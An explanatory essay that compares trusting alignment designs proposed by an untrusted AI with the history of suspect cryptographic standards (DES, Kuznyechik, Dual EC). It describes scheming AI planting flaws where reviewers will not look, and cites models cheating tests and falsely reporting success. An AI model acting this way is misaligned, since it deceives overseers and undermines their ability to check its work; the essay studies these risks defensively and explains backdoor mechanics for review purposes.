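# Adopting designs proposed by an untrusted AI: lessons from backdoored cryptographic standards

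## What it means to adopt a design from a source you do not trust

Adopting a design from an untrusted source means relying on work you cannot fully check, done by someone who knows the subject better than you do and may gain if the work fails. Cryptographers, who design methods for keeping information secret and detecting tampering, have faced this problem since the 1970s. Suppose a standards body needs a new cipher, and the people best able to design one work for an intelligence agency whose job includes reading other people's messages. The agency's draft contains tables of numbers with no explanation of where they came from. The body can reject the draft and use a design its own staff understand, which will probably be weaker, or publish the draft and let banks and governments rely on it.

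Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, are starting to face a similar choice. An AI might offer them a theory of why some training method produces honest models, an architecture for a neural network, or a specification of what a system should do. The AI is untrusted as long as nobody has shown that its aims match those of the people using it, so an untrusted AI need not be hostile. Like the standards body, the researchers have to decide what would justify using a proposal they don't fully understand.

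AI systems already do expert work in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that researchers found using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Finding flaws is a different skill from designing things well, but it is hard for specialists to review designs from a system that can find flaws they have missed.

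### Ciphers, random numbers and standards

A cipher uses a key to turn a message into unreadable text, which anyone with the right key can turn back into the message. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, the sender and receiver share one key. Such ciphers usually repeat a short series of operations, called a round, many times. One of these operations is often an S-box, a lookup table that replaces one short string of bits with another. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private.

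Designers normally publish everything about a cipher except the key, so the key has to be unpredictable. A random number generator supplies it. A computer gathers a small amount of physical unpredictability, for instance from the timing of events in its hardware, and an algorithm stretches this into a long stream of bits. The algorithm keeps an internal state, computes some output from it, updates the state and repeats. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output until fresh unpredictability is added, and can therefore work out the keys without attacking the cipher. This makes the generator a tempting target for sabotage, and the best-known example is Dual EC, a random number generator standardised with a backdoor.

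A standard is a published design that developers are advised or required to use so that their systems work together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the cryptographic standards for the civilian side of the US government, and much of the world follows them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits industry committees, including one that writes standards for banks. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national bodies vote on draft standards. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the US government, has a separate remit. Soghoian (2026) explains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, while an NSA notice of 2 December 2026 was addressed to the owners of systems that hold classified information.

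Developers have good reasons to follow these bodies. A phone and a web server from different makers can communicate only if both use the same algorithm, and governments often buy only products that comply. Few programmers can judge a cipher, and the standard one is the easiest to defend afterwards. Abandoning a standard is slow, though. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certification authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) whose keys use an algorithm called P-256. Even this change, which affects one use of one algorithm in one browser, means that every site relying on such a key needs a new certificate by that date, or its visitors will see a full-page warning.

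### Backdoors and bugs

A backdoor is a hidden property of a design that gives an advantage to anyone who knows about it. This differs from a bug in one implementation. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled some lines in its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The change left the library's random number generator with only about 32,000 possible starting points on a given type of machine, few enough for an attacker to try them all. When the mistake was discovered in 2008, Debian restored the lines and users replaced their keys. Copies of OpenSSL elsewhere never had the problem, because the flaw was in one version of the program and not in the algorithm.

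A backdoor in a design, by contrast, is present in every program that follows the standard faithfully, and no test that compares the program with the standard will detect it. Removing it requires changing the standard or departing from it. Anyone who finds a bug can use it, but a designer can sometimes build a backdoor that requires a secret number only the designer holds. Reviewers may then be able to show that a backdoor could exist but have no way to prove that it does.

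Some designs have weaknesses that nobody planted. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. By their account, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Once an attacker knows of such a flaw, it does users the same damage as a planted one.

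### Elliptic curves

Explaining Dual EC and the dispute over curve parameters takes a little mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of points $(x, y)$ that satisfy an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, plus one extra point that acts as zero. In the curves discussed here, $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime $p$, so only remainders after division by $p$ count.

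You can add two points on the curve by finding the third point where the line through them meets the curve and flipping the sign of its $y$ coordinate. To add a point to itself, you use the tangent at that point instead. The same formulas work modulo $p$, although there is no picture to draw. Adding $k$ copies of a point $P$ gives the multiple $kP$.

On the toy curve $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$ modulo 17, repeatedly doubling the point $P = (5, 1)$ gives $2P = (6, 3)$, $4P = (3, 1)$ and $8P = (13, 7)$. Adding $P$ then gives $9P = (7, 6)$. This takes four steps, whereas adding one $P$ at a time would take eight. The saving grows rapidly with the size of the multiplier. To compute $kP$ for a $k$ of 256 binary digits, doubling and adding needs at most about 510 steps.

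The reverse problem is to recover the 9 from $(5, 1)$ and $(7, 6)$. On the toy curve you can list the multiples, since there are only 19 points. A standard 256-bit curve has about $2^{256}$ points, and the best general method known to the public takes about $2^{128}$ steps, far more than any computer can carry out. Because $kP$ is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the owner can publish it and keep $k$ as a private key.

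The prime $p$, the coefficients $a$ and $b$, and the starting point $P$ are parameters, which are fixed numbers or tables that a designer had to choose as part of a design. Everyone who uses P-256, one of NIST's curves, uses the same parameters.

Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that recovering $k$ is infeasible at standard sizes. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) makes the same point about public-key cryptography in general. One can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. The belief came into question for the smaller standard curves in December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate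 and widespread threat". Neither the agencies nor the companies said which algorithms were affected.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes P-256 and the Curve25519 family but omits the larger curve P-384. He concluded that 256-bit curves are likely broken or significantly weaker than people thought, and that P-384 might serve as a stopgap. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384, which would explain the list even without a new attack. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard a rumour of a break of P-256 from a source he considers reliable. Schneier added that "broken" can mean weaker than designed and not necessarily exploitable.

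As of 5 December 2026, nobody has published a practical way to recover $k$ on a properly chosen standard curve, but for 256-bit curves that is less reassuring than it was a month earlier. The older disputes about elliptic curves do not depend on the outcome, because both designers and critics assumed that recovering $k$ was infeasible.

### Handing alignment research to AI

AI developers hope to have AI systems do a growing share of alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical version of this plan. A developer has an AI agent, Agent N, and wants to build a more capable successor, Agent N+1. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align the successor, and together they ultimately estimate the probability, given the evidence, that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If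 that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Developers hope that if each increase in capability is small, each agent will be able to do the work of aligning the next.

Early on, people set the targets and weigh the evidence while the agents run experiments. Later the agents propose new lines of research and new measures of success. They also begin to assemble safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body judging the results of a grant. By then the alignment team is in roughly the same position as the standards body was, because it has an expert's finished work and limited means of checking it.

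Much of the checking involves what the same authors call hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test on a weak, safe model reveals about a powerful one. In many sciences, people correct bad judgements by trying again, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe may deploy it before anyone notices the mistake. Cryptography is only partly better off, because researchers can attack a cipher in the laboratory as often as they like, but spies who break one in the field keep it secret.

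### Three reasons for distrust

An AI's proposal can be bad because the AI is scheming, because training has taught it to please reviewers, or because it has made an honest mistake, and the defences against these differ.

Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. A schemer puts the flaw where it expects nobody to look and may do excellent work everywhere else, so a good record is weak evidence that its next design is sound. This case is the closest to a hostile intelligence agency, and the one that cryptography's defences most obviously suit. Reviewers can limit the proposer's choices, reward others for breaking the design, or alter the design so that a planted flaw would stop working, all without having to find out what the proposer wanted.

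An AI with no hidden aim can still mislead. Developers train models partly on human approval, and on tasks that people judge badly, they approve some incorrect work. Training then removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite crude examples from superseded models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most of this behavior today, but the concern is the same tendency in work where they can't detect it.

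More review of the same kind helps less than one would expect. If two reviewers each catch nine errors in ten and their oversights are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But if training has selected for errors that reviewers tend to miss, the second reviewer will mostly miss what the first missed. A better defence is a test that does not depend on anyone's approval, such as an experiment with a measurable result or a proof that a computer checks. Developers can also try to improve the training signal.

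Honest mistakes are the most familiar problem, and replication is the usual answer to them. Looking for motives doesn't help, because honest mistakes have none. AI complicates replication in two ways. First, some of its mistakes don't resemble human ones. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Second, copies of one model share their weights and training data, so ten copies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Replication by a different model, or by people working from scratch, provides stronger evidence.

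A flawed proposal can look exactly the same in all three cases, so a team can rarely diagnose the cause before choosing a defence.

### Three questions for every case

Because the proposer's motives are so hard to establish, it makes sense to ask about the design and the review instead.

*What could the proposer choose freely?* An author who needs an S-box that rearranges the 256 possible values of a byte can pick from $256!$ tables, a number with 507 digits. With that many tables, the author could find one with almost any hidden property. An explanation of the choice helps only to the extent that it rules out the alternatives. The free choices in a theory are harder to count, but they include which definitions to adopt, what to assume, and which experiments to report.

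What reviewers can check varies a good deal, even within cryptography. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a commentary on the HAWK and AES attacks, observes that an attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtler result that only speeds up an attack, like the one on AES, is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but its value depends on the wording of the theorem, and judging that often takes a human expert.

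A flaw in an untrusted design can be exposed or disabled. Exposing it depends on people trying to break the design and reporting when they succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this as how cryptographic systems come to be trusted, though every earlier public attempt had missed the weaknesses they announced. Disabling a flaw can be easier. If a standard contains a suspicious number, its users can sometimes replace it with one they generated themselves, which disables any backdoor that depended on the old number, even if they never learn whether there was one. A team that receives a theory from an AI may have no such number to replace.

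## The DES and Kuznyechik S-boxes: tables whose origin was not explained

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that a team at IBM had designed after a banking customer asked for a way to protect messages between cash machines and the bank's central computer. IBM submitted the design to the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, and the NSA gave IBM technical advice. The government published the whole algorithm, including the tables called S-boxes, but the designers' reasons for choosing those tables stayed secret for 17 years.

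People still disagree about how much the NSA shaped the design. Walter Tuchman of the IBM team insisted that the agency "did not dictate a single wire", as quoted in the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. But according to the NSA's own declassified internal history, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance, worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes, and tried to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. If that account is right, the NSA helped strengthen the S-boxes while weakening the cipher by shortening its key.

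Outsiders suspected a trapdoor in DES, with some reason. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford found regularities in the tables. These could have come from a planted weakness or from a careful defence against an attack, and nobody outside could tell which. A Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering in 1978 but published only an unclassified summary of its findings, so outsiders had to take its verdict on trust too.

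### How differences pass through a table

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and runs 16 rounds. Each round scrambles one half with part of the key and XORs the result with the other half. XOR, written $\oplus$, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The scrambling relies on eight S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Without them, every output bit would be a linear function of the input and key bits, and anyone could find the key by solving linear equations.

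Differential cryptanalysis is a way of finding the key by encrypting pairs of messages. The attacker needs to get messages of their own choosing encrypted under the unknown key, and picks two that differ in known positions. Just before each S-box, the cipher XORs six key bits $k$ into six message bits. If the message bits are $a$ in one encryption and $b$ in the other, the difference between the two inputs to the S-box is

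$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The key has cancelled. The attacker doesn't know what enters the S-box, but does know how the two inputs differ.

The table then turns input differences into output differences unevenly. In the first DES S-box, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with the input difference 110100. One pair is 000100 and 110000, which the table sends to 1101 and 1111, so the outputs differ by 0010. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two pairs. Only eight of them occur, and 0010 occurs for eight pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

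The attacker chains such predictions together, round after round, into a pattern of differences. The chance that a pair of messages follows the whole pattern is roughly the product of the chances at each active S-box, meaning each one whose inputs differ. This product is tiny, so the attacker needs an enormous number of pairs. But a pair that follows the pattern reveals information about the key. For example, only 16 of the 64 possible inputs to the first S-box turn a difference of 110100 into 0010. In the last round the attacker can read the message bits off the ciphertext, which leaves 16 candidates for six key bits instead of 64. More pairs narrow these down.

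Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began developing the method in 1988 and published it in the early 1990s. Their attack on all 16 rounds of DES requires about $2^{47.2}$ chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes of text. The number of messages is smaller than the number of possible keys, $2^{56}$, so the attack drew a lot of interest. However, the attacker would need the key's owner to encrypt all that text, whereas anyone can try keys on their own computer.

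### What the designers had known

The DES S-boxes resisted the new attack, differential cryptanalysis, much better than randomly chosen tables would have. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design them, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), which published the design criteria. He said the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had built the tables to withstand it.

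Some of the criteria limit the attacker's odds directly. For any input difference, no output difference may occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the example above is exactly at the limit. Other criteria make differences spread. For instance, if two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and these differences affect further S-boxes in the next round. Coppersmith uses such arguments to show that a pattern must involve an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round, each of which multiplies the pattern's probability by a quarter or less.

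There was one exception, a pattern with three neighbouring active S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The team added a criterion just for this case and searched for tables that made the pattern as unlikely as possible. The best probability they left to the attacker was

$$\frac{7}{32} \times \frac{4}{32} \times \frac{5}{32} = \frac{35}{8192} \approx \frac{1}{234}$$

for each round with active S-boxes. Biham and Shamir's attack has to get through six such rounds. Multiplying 1/234 by itself six times gives about $2^{-47.2}$, which is where their $2^{47.2}$ messages come from. IBM's designers had set the price of the attack in the 1970s.

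Coppersmith was not a neutral witness, as he acknowledges. His account is still good evidence, because anyone can check the tables against the criteria, and Biham and Shamir had measured the tables' resistance to differential cryptanalysis before he explained it. But his account can't rule out a second purpose. More than one set of tables meets the criteria, so in principle someone could have picked a qualifying set that also had a hidden property. Decades of study have found no such property.

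The team kept the criteria secret because, after discussions with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. *Data Encryption Standard* quotes a passage from the journalist Steven Levy in which Tuchman recalls that IBM numbered the documents and locked them in safes. The secrecy hurt designers elsewhere, such as the Japanese company NTT, which proposed a cipher called FEAL. Researchers broke versions of FEAL with differential techniques in 1988 and 1990.

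### The weaknesses that remained

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui found a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which looks for linear equations between message, ciphertext and key bits that hold noticeably more or less than half the time. The DES criteria covered this only partly, by requiring that no *single* output bit of an S-box be close to a linear function of the input bits. Coppersmith acknowledges that a rule covering every *combination* of output bits would have protected better, and to the best of his recollection the team had no such rule. *Data Encryption Standard* reports that the attack needs $2^{43}$ messages, which the attacker has to know but need not choose. That was still impractical, but better than differential cryptanalysis, the attack the tables were designed to resist.

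The unexplained choice of S-boxes had made DES stronger, but its short key eventually made it unsafe. A 56-bit key has about $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ possible values, and no S-box can stop an attacker from trying them all. Anyone could see this from the published standard. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine costing 20 million dollars could find a key in a day, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for under 250,000 dollars that took 56 hours. Users who didn't want to wait for a new standard could encrypt three times with two different keys, which Coppersmith recommends as a defence against both exhaustive search and differential cryptanalysis.

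### The Russian table and its designers' account

The Russian standards Streebog (2012) and Kuznyechik (2015) raised the same problem, although this time the designers did offer an explanation. Streebog is a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and Kuznyechik is a cipher. The Russian committee TC26 designed both under the supervision of the security service FSB. Both standards use the same S-box, $\pi$, which replaces each byte with another, and the specifications give it only as a list of 256 numbers.

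The designers gave their account in stages while they were asking ISO to adopt the algorithms. According to slides by the Israeli cryptographer Orr Dunkelman, the Russian delegation said at a meeting in Berlin in November 2017 that they had drawn tables at random until they found a good one. The project's editors, Shishkin and Marshalko, then wrote in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* (2018) that the table dated from 2007 and came from a "pseudo-random search" with five criteria, including resistance to differential and linear attack. They added, "No secret structure was enforced during construction of the S-box."

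Other people had already found some structure. In *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015) had broken the table into smaller components and called the choice of components "puzzling". Perrin and Udovenko found a second, different description in 2017. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), Perrin gave a third, much simpler description and argued that it had to be the structure the designers had used.

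Perrin's description treats the 256 bytes as a number system with its own addition, which is XOR, and its own multiplication. In this system every byte except 0 is a power of one particular byte, $\alpha$. To look up a byte, write it as $\alpha^{i+17j}$. For 240 of the 256 inputs, the output is then

$$\pi(\alpha^{i+17j}) = \kappa(16-i) \oplus (\alpha^{17})^{s(j)},$$

where $i$ runs from 1 to 16 and $j$ from 0 to 14. Here $\kappa$ is a simple rule that turns a number from 0 to 15 into a byte, and $s$ puts the numbers 0 to 14 in a different order. Two shorter equations cover the other 16 inputs. The byte 2, for example, is $\alpha$ itself, so $i = 1$ and $j = 0$. The first term is 220, the second is 1, and their XOR is 221, which is the entry in the published table.

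Each output is therefore the XOR of one part that depends only on $i$ and another that depends only on $j$. This is a lot of structure for an S-box, which is meant to remove structure from the data it processes.

### Counting short descriptions

Perrin's first argument that a random search is unlikely to have produced such a table is that very few tables have the structure he found. Of the $256! \approx 2^{1684}$ possible tables, only about $2^{82.6}$ have it, so the chance that a random table does is about $2^{-1601}$. In his question-and-answer page, *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020), he compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

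The obvious objection is that Perrin defined the family after he had seen the table, and any table belongs to some tiny family if you define the family afterwards. His slides for an internet standards meeting, *Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), and later slides titled *ISO Update* (2020) give a better argument that avoids this problem by counting programs instead.

Programmers found that they could write $\pi$ as a program of 165 characters in the language C. At seven bits per character, that is 1,155 bits. The number of bit strings of that length or shorter is $2^{1156} - 1$. Most of them are gibberish, and each working program produces at most one table, so fewer than $2^{1156}$ tables can have a C program this short. The chance that a random table is among them is at most

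$$\frac{2^{1156}}{2^{1684}} = 2^{-528}.$$

Someone else implemented the table in 78 bytes of machine code for ordinary PC processors. This is 624 bits, so the same calculation gives $2^{625} / 2^{1684} = 2^{-1059}$. A typical random table has no description much shorter than the table itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables.

A short program for $\pi$ would mean nothing in a language invented to include $\pi$ as a single command. But C and the PC instruction set are both older than the table, so nobody designed them with it in mind.

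The designers' search for a good table does not explain the short program either. If they drew $n$ tables and kept the best, the chance that any of the $n$ had such a short program is at most $n$ times the chance for a single table. Drawing $2^{80}$ tables would have taken a million computers, each testing a million tables a second, tens of thousands of years, and would have raised the bound only from $2^{-1059}$ to $2^{-979}$.

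Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019), in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search*, calculated how rare various properties are among random tables. According to Perrin's slides, about one random table in $2^{80.6}$ resists differential attack as well as $\pi$ does. So even without the hidden structure, a random search would not have found a table this good. Methods that improve a table step by step can find one, and at an ISO meeting in April 2019 two experts asked whether the designers had used such a method. Vasily Shishkin, answering for the designers, said they had not and that they had drawn each table independently.

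### The designers' reply

*Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019), the minutes of that meeting, gives the fullest account of the Russian side. Shishkin said that the designers hadn't known of the structure and had never hidden how they worked. He argued that almost any S-box has some structure, which matters only if it leads to an attack. He also said that Russia used the algorithms to protect its own classified information, so planting a weakness in them would be "dumb". He agreed that the table was sub-optimal and said the designers would have changed it if they had known.

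The Russian delegates were right that ISO had kept other algorithms in its standards that researchers had actually broken, and that argument is reasonable. Their argument from government use is weaker. Tanja Lange, one of the experts present, replied that the US had also recommended Dual EC for government use.

A random S-box would almost certainly have none of the structures known from the literature, so the claim that almost any S-box has structure is wrong. Perrin reports that the designers' side counted about $2^{1488}$ tables with such structures and remarked that this was approaching the total of $2^{1684}$. The exponents look close, but the total is $2^{196}$ times larger.

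The S-box of AES, which replaced DES after an open competition, also has a very short description, but the AES designers published that description and gave their reasons for it. A simple structure is not a defect in itself and can make a cipher faster. The problem with $\pi$ is that its designers said it had no structure.

The designers' description of their procedure didn't help their case either. According to the minutes, Shishkin said that they chose the table one byte at a time and checked only afterwards that it was a permutation, with no value appearing twice. Taken literally, this would never have worked, since the chance that 256 independently drawn bytes are all different is about $2^{-364}$. The minutes may be inaccurate, because Perrin says the designers told him privately that they used a standard shuffling method that always gives a permutation. Nobody can check this, because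 they also told him that they had lost the program.

Perrin rejects the idea that the designers meant they had picked at random from a small set of structured tables. He compares it to someone who promises five random numbers between 0 and a million, produces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and then explains that they rolled dice. This interpretation also doesn't fit the memo, which denied any secret structure.

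### Attacks since then

No published attack threatens either algorithm. Perrin looked for an attack and didn't find one. *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) found that the structure doesn't help with one type of attack, which looks for properties of the data that survive encryption.

The structure is of some use to attackers, though. In *Extended Differential Cryptanalysis of Kuznyechik*, Stănică, Dutta and Mandal (2025) pair each input with the result of multiplying it by one constant and XORing in another. When they multiply by 2, one output difference of $\pi$ occurs for 64 of the 256 inputs, compared with at most 8 for ordinary differences, which use only the XOR. They trace this excess to the hidden structure and use a similar excess to recover the full 256-bit key from a two-round version of Kuznyechik with fewer than 241,000 encryptions.

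The real cipher has nine rounds, and the advantage fades quickly. Their best patterns are about 37 times more likely than comparable ordinary ones at two rounds, but only about three times more likely at four. They also ran a statistical test on nine rounds of a simplified version, but they call the result exploratory because they chose the final settings after a preliminary screening. For comparison, Shishkin mentioned in 2019 that researchers had a practical attack on five rounds of AES, which has at least ten, and nobody considers AES broken because of it.

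### What a false account is evidence of

The counting argument refutes the designers' statement that the table came out of a random search with no structure imposed. It doesn't explain why they made that statement. Bruce Schneier called the S-box "almost certainly an intentional backdoor" in *Cryptanalyzing a Pair of Russian Encryption Algorithms* (2019). Perrin, who knows the table better, says he doesn't know, and that users don't need to. Stephan Krenn, who represented Austria at ISO, stressed that the experts weren't alleging a deliberate backdoor, and Dunkelman said he didn't believe there was one.

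Suspicion of $\pi$ has a technical basis. Arnaud Bannier had shown that a certain kind of backdoored cipher needs an S-box that maps a regular partition of its inputs to a similar partition of its outputs. In *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, Perrin and Bonnetain (2019) point out that $\pi$ also maps one regular partition to another, but that its input partition is of a different type from the one Bannier's construction requires. They also note that Streebog's other main component has an undisclosed structure built on the same number system, and that nobody fully understands how the two components interact.

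Designers might hide a table's structure because they had planted a backdoor, or because they had used a classified method to make the table stronger, as IBM did. Delegates who hadn't built the table might also have repeated what colleagues told them. The false account makes a backdoor more likely than it was before, because honest designers with nothing to hide would seldom give a false account, but it isn't enough to establish which of these explanations is correct.

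The false account more certainly weakens every other claim that rests on the designers' word. Reviewers can still trust the figure for $\pi$'s resistance to differential attack, because anyone can recompute it, but they can no longer rely on the assurance that the five criteria were the only ones. Silence, as with DES, leaves reviewers to investigate without help, but a false account can also send them in the wrong direction. Anyone who believed that $\pi$ was random had no reason to look for attacks that use its structure, so years of possible analysis were lost.

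ISO never had to settle the question of intent. It postponed its decision on Kuznyechik for a six-month study, and in January 2020 Perrin summed up the cipher's standing there as "bad". Streebog, which ISO had adopted in 2018, remained a standard. At the 2019 meeting, the French delegate had asked whether the designers could replace the S-box. Shishkin said this would be very difficult because Russia and other former Soviet countries had already standardised the algorithms, and a colleague added that they were in a lot of hardware and software. Another Russian expert told the meeting that scientists in Russia had already used Perrin's structure to find a better S-box.

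## Dual EC: a random number generator standardised with a backdoor

Cryptographers know exactly how the designers of Dual EC, which came from the NSA, could exploit it, whereas nobody has found a way for the designers of DES or Kuznyechik to exploit their S-boxes. Whoever chose Dual EC's constants could have kept a secret number that lets them predict all later output from a short stretch of it. Two researchers explained this publicly in August 2007. By then NIST and ISO had both adopted the generator as a standard, and NIST did not drop it until 2014.

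### From one output to the next state

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, usually P-256, and two fixed points on it, $P$ and $Q$. Its state is a number $s$. Let $x(R)$ be the $x$ coordinate of a point $R$. At each step the generator computes $sQ$, drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of $x(sQ)$ and outputs the other 240. It then replaces $s$ with $x(sP)$.

An observer who sees a full block of output can almost recover the point $sQ$. Only 16 bits are missing, and about half of the 65,536 ways to fill them in fit a point on the curve. This should be harmless, because the next state depends on $sP$. To get from $sQ$ to $sP$, the observer would seem to need $s$, and cryptographers believe that recovering such a multiplier is infeasible.

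Someone who knows a number $d$ with $P = dQ$ can avoid that problem by multiplying the recovered point by $d$:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

The $x$ coordinate of the result is the next state. The missing bits leave about 32,000 candidates, but the attacker can identify the right one by checking them against a little more output. The attacker can then predict later output without having found $s$.

The toy curve with 19 points shows the arithmetic. Let $Q = (5, 1)$, and suppose the designer picks $d = 9$ and publishes $P = 9Q = (7, 6)$. A user whose state is 4 outputs the $x$ coordinate of $4Q = (3, 1)$, which is 3. The designer sees 3, works out that the point was $(3, 1)$ or its mirror image, and multiplies it by 9. Since $19Q$ is zero, $9 \times 4Q = 36Q = 17Q = (6, 14)$. The user's next state is therefore 6, and the next output will be $x(6Q) = 16$. The mirror image leads to the same state.

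Some number $d$ always links the two points, even if they were chosen honestly, because every point on such a curve (apart from zero) is a multiple of every other. It is a backdoor only if someone knows it. A saboteur would pick $d$ at random and compute one point from the other, while an honest designer would pick both points at random. *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) points out that both procedures produce pairs of points with exactly the same distribution, so no test of the constants can show which one was used. An outsider could find $d$ only by solving the hard problem of computing a discrete logarithm on the curve.

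Perrin could refute the Russian designers' account because their table had a structure that random tables lack. Dual EC has no such structure to find. An honest designer also can't easily prove their innocence afterwards, because nobody can prove that they don't know the backdoor's secret number.

### How it became a standard

Much of the history comes from emails and drafts that became public after 2013. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) use them to trace how the design spread. In 2003 an ISO committee had a draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC, with the same $P$ and $Q$ that NIST later published. ISO agreed, and its 2005 standard included the generator.

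The American text came from ANSI's banking committee. John Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* (2013), recalls that the committee's project had become mainly a US government effort, run by NIST and the NSA. Kelsey was a NIST cryptographer and one of the two authors listed on NIST's version.

In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where $Q$ came from. Johnson answered that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. Whoever held that private key could easily calculate $d$. Johnson added that one could also generate $Q$ in a standard way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

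By January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, had worked out the backdoor. Certicom applied for patents both on using it, for example to give police access to encrypted traffic, and on avoiding it. Brown later wrote that the patent was partly a quiet way of making the possibility of a backdoor public. The application went online in July 2006 and explained the backdoor clearly, but few people noticed it until December 2013.

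Meanwhile, academics had found a different flaw. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was biased, so an observer who knew no secret could predict bits slightly better than by chance. The advantage was about 0.1%, which Green (2013), in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, considers disqualifying for a cryptographic generator. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved the attack and called the generator insecure. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias.

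Nine months later NIST changed the algorithm. Users of the 2006 version could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. This often broke the link between one output and the next state, and so disabled the backdoor. The 2007 version added another state update at the end of each request, which restored the link. The official reason was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have given the same protection without helping an attacker.

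*Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), a web page on research by Bernstein, Lange and two colleagues, suggests that NIST added the extra data to make Dual EC consistent with its other generators, not knowing about the backdoor, and that the NSA had the standard changed when it noticed the effect on the backdoor. No published document confirms this. If the theory is right, NIST partly disabled the backdoor by accident, through a routine improvement, and then helped to repair it.

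### The public warning and the disclosures

The August 2007 warning was a short talk by two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, at a cryptography conference. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* set out the algebra and described a test in which they replaced $Q$ with a point whose secret they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, but said that the generator's security depended on a single instance of the hard problem and that its designer might already know the answer.

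In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, published that November, Schneier (2007) advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. He also noted that anyone who solved that one instance of the underlying problem could break every copy of the generator. NIST wrote to him that it was keeping the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

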